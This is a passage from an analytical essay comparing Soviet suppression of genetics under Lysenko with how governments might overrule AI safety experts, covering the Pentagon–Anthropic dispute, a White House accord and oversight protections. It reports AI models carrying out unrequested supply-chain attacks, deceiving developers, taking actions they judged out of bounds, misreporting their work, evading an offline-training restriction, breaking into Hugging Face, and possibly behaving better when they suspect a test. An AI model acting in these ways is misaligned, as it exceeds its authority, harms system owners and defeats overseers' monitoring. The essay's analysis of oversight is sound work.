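| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Ban struck down | Ban upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court had the same record and did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without malice, but the majority held that under the second law a model can be a risk even if its developer means no harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought that law required malice too.

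Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the government's evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon reasonably feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

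The rest of the government's case was weaker. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Nearly every software supplier can do the same. The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires before a ban, but the majority considered this a harmless error.

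The Pentagon's behaviour also fits poorly with the idea that Claude was too risky to use. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. But Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted article and a weak source for anything but his words, cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Perhaps the military had no replacement ready. Michael also said that Anthropic forbade using Claude for weapons development and battlefield management, which is much broader than the two limits in most accounts, though he may have meant Anthropic's general terms of service.

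On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request, saying the case raised no question broad enough to need a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

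In one of the briefs, a think tank close to Trump urged the court to rule against Anthropic and cited the company's own statements about the threats that advanced AI poses (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The majority had ruled that those statements played no part in the ban, so the brief may not affect the result. But a company whose warnings are quoted against it in court has a reason to publish fewer of them, even if they are accurate.

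The Pentagon did not make Anthropic change its judgment. Anthropic kept both limits, though it says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in business. It could afford this because, unlike a Soviet biologist, it did not depend on the state for its income. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on the stock market, the largest sum any company has raised this way.

A smaller company might have given in, and for a time it seemed that every vendor might face a similar demand. The first draft of GSA's contract clause, which appeared in March, would have given the government a licence to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose". The law firm Baker Botts concluded that this would override vendors' safety policies. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic had objected to the same condition in its dispute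 with the Pentagon.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the second half of 2026 the American government also began to demand more safety work from AI companies, though most of its demands were not legally binding. It was responding to incidents that summer in which AI systems got into computer systems without permission. In July, for example, a large number of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

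On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to review the auditor's reports. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary system in which the government would examine advanced models before release. The accord relied on the companies instead, and Trump called it "self-policing".

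The administration's reason was that heavy regulation would slow American companies. Trump has also dismissed safety concerns as a conspiracy to damage the economy and help China, according to AFP. Critics say the accord is vague and covers only six companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump described it as "morally binding".

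The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications, except where a statute uses the older term. The order cites the technology's promise and rapid progress. The change does not directly harm safety research, but AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. Officials who write carefully about safety now have to use the same word for an ordinary chatbot.

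On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Michael, the Pentagon official who had spent the year in dispute with Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. Its recommendations are due after 120 days, in February 2027.

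Clayton has taken a stricter line than the accord. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he says that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and that the task force is considering compulsory incident reports. His example was Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. Compulsory reporting would make safety problems harder to hide, whatever the political motive. But a company deciding how frankly to report would be dealing with Michael, who has called one of its competitors, or the company itself, a national security risk.

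The FTC opened its own investigation of several AI companies. Ferguson has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would shut out competitors. His suspicion is reasonable because large companies can bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones, but it also lets officials discount a warning without examining the evidence for it.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to hold the first board reviews by then. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, but the companies will choose and pay the auditors.

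The White House statement about that meeting also said that officials and companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that AI companies' recent discoveries affecting cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." The assessment may well be correct, and nobody has reported that an expert disagreed or that officials altered anyone's findings. But the statement, as CNA reports it, mentions no study that outside cryptographers could check, and those companies were negotiating with the same officials over how strictly the government would oversee them.

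## Could a state AI programme overrule its safety experts in the same way?

A government could overrule its AI safety experts much as the Soviet state overruled its geneticists, but it would need more control over AI than the American government has now. Several American companies build advanced models, courts and elections limit the president, and foreign institutes test American systems. A single secret project would remove many of these obstacles. The Chinese government already has more of that control, though outsiders know little about how it treats safety findings.

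No scholar seems to have applied the Lysenko case to AI, so the comparison is an inference from history. The nearest published comparisons are not about AI safety. Crease (2025), in *Can we compare Donald Trump’s health chief to Soviet science boss*, asks whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the US health secretary, resembles Lysenko. The Daily Economy's *China’s AI Hype Echoes Mao’s ‘Satellite’ Era* likens Chinese claims about AI to the Great Leap Forward, when officials called their record harvests "satellites" after the Soviet Sputnik. The commentary is about exaggerated abilities and does not discuss ignored dangers.

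### The six conditions

Six conditions helped Lysenko to prevail. Nobody can tell from one case whether all of them were necessary.

| Condition in the Soviet case | What it would look like in AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A promise made under pressure, such as new wheat in two to three years | Someone promises a result by a political deadline that leaves no time for safety tests | Leaders drop a deadline after a bad test |
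| One patron with the last word | One official decides on release and nobody can reverse it | Courts, legislators or company boards overturn the decision |
| Proof by report instead of test, such as farm questionnaires | Developers or agencies certify their own systems | Outsiders test the systems and publish the failures |
| Critics recast as disloyal | Officials treat a safety warning as sabotage or as help to a rival country | Critics keep their jobs and funding |
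| Control of every body that could contradict | One government runs the laboratories, the evaluators and the journals | Rival companies and foreign institutes examine the same systems |
| Slow or unclear signs of failure, such as yields that vary with the weather | Flaws appear rarely, or only long after release | Failures are frequent and public before they do much harm |

Townhall's opinion piece *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (November 2026) urges President Trump to aim the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in research, at curing cancer before his term ends, which it calls "very doable". The term ends in January 2029, about 26 months after the article appeared. Doctors commonly judge cancer treatments by how many patients are alive after five years, so nobody could confirm a cure by then even if an AI system designed one immediately. Soviet breeders had the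 same problem in 1931, when the party wanted new wheat in less time than the plants needed. But the cancer deadline is one columnist's proposal, and no official seems to have adopted it.

No American official has the final say over AI that Stalin had over genetics. Trump's accord with the AI companies and his Super Intelligence Force have no legal power behind them, and two courts reached opposite results on the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. Novak reports in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that the Democrats won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 252 of the 435 House seats in the November elections. He expects them to investigate the administration's dealings with AI companies from January. Novak is openly hostile to Trump, and the investigations are only a forecast, but the new majorities will be able to demand documents and testimony.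 In 1948 a Soviet geneticist could appeal only to Stalin, who had edited Lysenko's speech. China is closer to the Soviet case, because no court or opposition party there can overrule the Communist Party.

Proof by report is more common. American agencies rely largely on vendors' accounts of their own models, and under the accord the companies choose and pay their own auditors. The best evidence that this condition is not met comes from Britain. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated hacking exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in 29.2% of runs the model, without being asked, completed a supply-chain attack, in which a hacker plants malicious code in software that others will install. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3% of runs, and an older one never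 did, though the institute tested that one less.

Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive developers, and in some runs it reasoned that an action was out of bounds and then took it anyway. The institute noted that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off and that Astra may have acted differently because it suspected a simulation. Even so, this is a measured result that somebody with the same access could check, unlike anything from Lysenko's questionnaires.

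The British result also shows that the American government does not control every body that could contradict it. But it was not a hard test of the institute's independence, because British ministers had told the institute to study cyberattacks, among other risks, and no minister's career depended on an OpenAI product. A finding that embarrassed the British government over its own AI projects would be stronger evidence of independence.

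The Pentagon came closest to portraying a critic as disloyal when it called Anthropic a supply chain risk. Such labels are common in democracies. Kragh notes that Western propaganda during the Cold War linked some scientific views to Marxist values to discredit them, but finds that only the Soviet Union and its allies directly suppressed theories for political reasons. Critics of the AI industry, including some who work in it, still speak freely. After July's break-in at Hugging Face, over 1,300 employees of leading laboratories signed an open letter urging the industry to slow down, according to Townhall. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, in Common Dreams, reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI, and that a member of Congress called for a ban on superintelligence.

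This freedom is good evidence about the present, but less so about the future. Biologists at Moscow State University openly criticized Lysenko in February 1948, six months before the ban.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI recently accepted an unwelcome finding from its own safety staff. On 28 September 2026 it said that internal tests had led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October.

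OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back and did not always report accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. The model also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The article calls it rare for a major developer to shelve a model on safety grounds.

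Jain's wording suggests that the model had to meet a standard before release. The night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the engineers had to prove that the rocket would fail, and they could not. If OpenAI had asked its testers to prove that the new Astra would cause harm, the model might well be on sale now.

However, the decision is a weak guide to what a government would do. Outsiders know about the tests only through OpenAI, so they cannot check how close the decision was. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and another of its models had accessed an Australian health database. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for slower development that same month, so Jain was not publicly contradicting him, which would have been the most important parallel with Vavilov.

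Jain also said that OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models that it releases to users. A state programme might use its models only internally, in a ministry, an intelligence agency or a laboratory, and a rule that covers only public releases would then never apply.

Internal use carries risks too. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to train offline got around that restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training its most capable models and using them with outside tools. The monitoring worked, but OpenAI has said that its review of past tests could uncover more incidents, so earlier alarms may have been missing or ignored.

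Outsiders can force such discoveries. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably done it, according to OpenAI's report and coverage in Fortune. If the victim had been a government office and the intruder a secret government model, the same people would have been in charge of both and could have kept the break-in quiet.

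### Does AI resemble physics?

A state wants AI that works in weapons, intelligence and industry, just as Stalin wanted a bomb that exploded. On this view, bad AI would fail publicly, so politicians would have to leave AI experts alone, as the party largely left physicists alone in 1949 when it cancelled its planned meeting on physics.

This argument is reasonable about capability, because an official who asks a model to write a program or translate an intercepted message quickly finds out whether it can. It is less clear whether capability requires free inquiry. The Daily Economy's *China’s AI Paradox* questions whether a state that suppresses intellectual freedom can tolerate the open inquiry that AI needs. An older commentary, South China Morning Post's *Risk of censorship to China’s AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, argues that Chinese companies focus on tools for industry, where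 political answers hardly matter. It credits Huawei's Pangu model with cutting the workload of staff who prevent rock bursts, sudden collapses in mines, by 82%. Soviet physics supports the second article, since it flourished while the police were arresting scientists.

A safety flaw is harder to detect than a lack of ability. Suppose a model does something dangerous and unauthorized in one task out of 10,000. Testers who give it 1,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the model then handles a million tasks a day, it will do something dangerous about 100 times a day. These numbers are invented, and testers can improve the odds by choosing tasks that are more likely to make the model misbehave, as the British institute did. But unlike Lysenko's wheat, a model might behave better when it suspects a test, and in that case more of the same tests will not help.

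So a ruler could reward the people who make a model capable and ignore those who say it is unsafe, and for some time nothing would go wrong. This happened with the RBMK reactor, which supplied electricity for years after engineers observed the flaw in its control rods. The reactor is probably a better comparison for AI than the bomb, because a bomb only has to work once.

A ruler would have his own reasons to fix a model that disobeyed him often or in ways he could see, because a government can't use a model it can't control. But in GPT-6.1 Astra, usefulness and restraint conflicted. Mint reports that the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became hard, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized behaviour. An official who sees only the finished work will prefer the persistent model. He also has little reason to care about a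 flaw that harms other people, just as a bad agronomist harmed the peasants far more than he harmed Stalin.

### Would the experts keep their leverage?

Soviet physicists had some protection because nobody else could build the bomb. AI researchers today might lose that protection if AI can do their work, since a government could then carry on without the people who objected.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans supervise this work, and the figure could be inflated because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic also says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May. That is less impressive as a measure of research than it sounds,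 because much of a researcher's job is deciding what to build and whether a result is real.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wrote that people still set the research priorities and that it hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

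An outside test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on one of Anthropic's models research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The test covered only two papers, and newer models may do better.

Suppose a programme needs the work of 1,000 researchers, and one researcher in 20 would follow any order. If the other 950 refuse, the programme stops, because 50 people cannot do the work. The programme would still need 740 people if AI did 26% of the work, but the 50 obedient ones would be enough if AI did 95%. In this invented example, researchers lose their leverage late and rather suddenly, which may be why today's figures look reassuring. But the remaining 5% could be the hardest part, and the few people who know how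 to do it would then have more leverage than ever.

Safety experts have less leverage than other researchers, because a programme can go on without an evaluator more easily than without the people who train the model. But *What just happened?*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that alignment researchers, who try to make AI do what people intend, played a major part in making models more capable over the past decade. If so, companies and governments also need them to improve their models, which would give them more leverage. The post regards this contribution as a failure, since it helped three leading companies push ahead "under the banner of safety".

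Soviet physicists had strong leverage, which let them keep their theories, but they still could not choose their work or safely complain about Beria. Leverage may likewise help an AI expert keep working without giving her any say over whether a system is safe to use.

### What a single secret project would remove

The United States has no single AI project, but some people want one. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs cannot be left in control of it. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs, and that governments should resist them.

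The most careful relevant analysis is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

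Rival companies employ people who can understand one another's systems and who gain by exposing faults in them. A single project would leave fewer such people outside it. It would also remove the incentive companies have, to some degree, to publish safety research, to look more responsible than their competitors, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. The project would be closer to the government, too. Forethought points out that the president's attention is limited, so he can involve himself much more closely in one project than in five.

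Merging the projects would give one patron the last word, as in the Soviet case, and make it much easier to control everyone who could contradict him. It could also recreate another feature of that case, a promise made under pressure. Forethought notes that a government that had merged its AI companies to beat China would find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead.

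A single project could have rules against this, such as limits on its legal powers or a duty to report its risk analyses. But a government could change those rules, whereas companies have to compete. Forethought had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it. One of its suggestions is to limit the project to safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, and have it share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Many outside experts would then still be working on almost the same systems, and some of them would notice flaws.

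There are serious arguments for a single project. Companies that race one another may cut safety work, while a project without domestic rivals could stop to investigate a warning sign. More projects also mean more chances for one of them to build something disastrous. If each of five projects independently had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 23%. But a project's risk also depends on how it treats its experts. A single project would be safer than the five only if its own risk stayed below 23%, and it might not if the project silenced its safety staff. The figure for five would also be lower than 23%, because the companies use similar methods and their risks are not independent. The 5% is only an illustration, as nobody has good estimates.

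*ai centralization and the one ring*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that presents only the case against a single project, grants at the start that it may be harder to keep safety standards high among many developers.

Secrecy would make each of these losses worse. A government would want to protect its project from spies, and Forethought counts better security as a likely advantage of merging, though a bigger target would also attract more determined thieves. The classification rules would also make it a crime for a worried engineer to tell anyone outside. After the Leningrad reactor accident of 1975, Soviet secrecy kept even the operators of similar reactors from learning what had happened.

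A single project is not inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if AI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can still make money after splitting the market. Governments can also contract with several firms, as the Pentagon does. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* considers a version run by several countries under a treaty. One patron would be less likely to have the final say in such a project, since each government could object, but the governments could also agree to suppress a finding that embarrassed them all.

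### Could safety become the orthodoxy?

Some critics fear the reverse, that officials and companies will enforce the opinions of safety experts and punish anyone who disagrees. *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*, published in the polemical newsletter The Dossier, claims that nobody can measure whether the industry's safeguards prevent a disaster, but that they do stop people from questioning progressive views on climate, gender and elections. Companies do train models to decline some political requests. But the article treats all safety work as one thing, and testing whether a model breaks into other people's computers is not obviously political.

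*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment research could serve censors, makes a stronger case because it concerns the tools. The same methods can teach a model to refuse to help build a weapon or to refuse to discuss a massacre, and the engineer needs to change little except the examples. The paper cites state efforts to build politically aligned models in countries including Vietnam, Russia, Belarus and Iran. It warns that private owners can do the same, and describes a chatbot deliberately adjusted to promote its owner's politics, including claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Better alignment methods would therefore also help a ruler who wanted obedient AI, even if the inventors of those methods never intended it.

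The field's habits also give some grounds for concern. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community that trains, funds and publishes its own researchers, largely outside established journals. Some members expect human-level AI within a few years and think peer review takes too long. But Lysenko also used a shortage of time to avoid careful tests, and errors can last a long time in a field that mostly judges itself. A sudden surge of government money for safety research might make this worse. Researchers would label whatever they were already doing as safety, and the first grant winners would help decide what counted as success.

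In one respect, the analogy with Lysenko fits the safety side uncomfortably well, because some safety claims, such as estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, are as hard to check as a forecast of the harvest in 20 years. Common Dreams quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20%, but another expert could sincerely offer 1% or 50%. The British finding about supply-chain attacks is easier to check, since a sceptic can run the same test. A government that dismissed a scientist for giving a low estimate of the risk would be closer to Kaftanov's order of 1948 than one that refused to license a model for failing a test that the model's makers could repeat. For now, the safety movement mostly lacks the power to do either. Its members persuade companies and write open letters, and a government that thinks they exaggerate can ignore them.

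### Protecting independent judgment

Both worries call for similar protections, since experts need to be able to report either that a system is dangerous or that it is not. The protections suggested most often are legal independence for evaluators, outside evaluators, and a right to publish.

Legal independence means that a minister cannot dismiss an evaluator, or change what she studies, because of a finding. The British and American institutes have little of it, since politicians changed the priorities of both in 2025. But legal independence does not protect evaluators if the government can rewrite the rules, as the Soviet government did when it packed VASKhNIL by decree in 1948.

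Courts that can block such a decree therefore matter at least as much as the statute. The American courts gave Anthropic some protection, but its one victory came almost six months after the ban began. A company with billions of dollars can wait that long for a ruling more easily than an evaluator who has lost her salary and her access to the model.

Outside evaluators help most when the developer neither chooses nor pays them. Townhall writes that the White House accord puts outside evaluators inside the laboratories, and it suggests that they could also check how companies use their computing power. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes an outside auditor rather than a resident one. An auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared, while a resident evaluator could have watched the alarm of 20 September and the two and a half hours that followed. But a resident may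 come to depend on the company's goodwill.

A ruler cannot fire foreign evaluators, but he can reject their findings. Soviet geneticists' links to the West counted against them once the Cold War had begun. An American official who disliked a British finding could similarly call it foreign interference, though other governments could still act on it.

A right to publish makes the other two protections more useful. If the Soviet institutes had published their letters about the RBMK's control rods, the operators would have known not to raise so many. It is also easier for a leader to do little about a private warning, such as the scientists' 1955 letter against Lysenko. The date of publication matters too. The Next Web reports that the British results on GPT-6 Astra came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier,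 but the public could not consider them before the model went on sale.

The main objection to publishing everything is that someone could learn to attack software from a detailed report on how a model does it. An evaluator can usually publish the rate of attacks and the test conditions, and give the method only to the developer and whoever needs to repair the software. A ruler could still abuse this exception by calling every embarrassing number a secret. That would be harder if someone outside the programme, such as a judge or a committee of legislators from both parties, decided what to withhold.

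Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes several measures of this sort, including stronger oversight by the legislature and the courts, tools for auditing a government that relies on AI, and a coalition of machine-learning researchers at the leading laboratories. It also suggests adding rules for government work to the models' instructions, and testing the models for honesty, lawfulness and a refusal to flatter. This would be a new kind of protection, because Soviet farm machinery could not refuse an unlawful order. The protection depends on who trains the model. A company might keep such instructions against a government's wishes, as Anthropic kept its two limits, but a government that trained its own model could leave them out.
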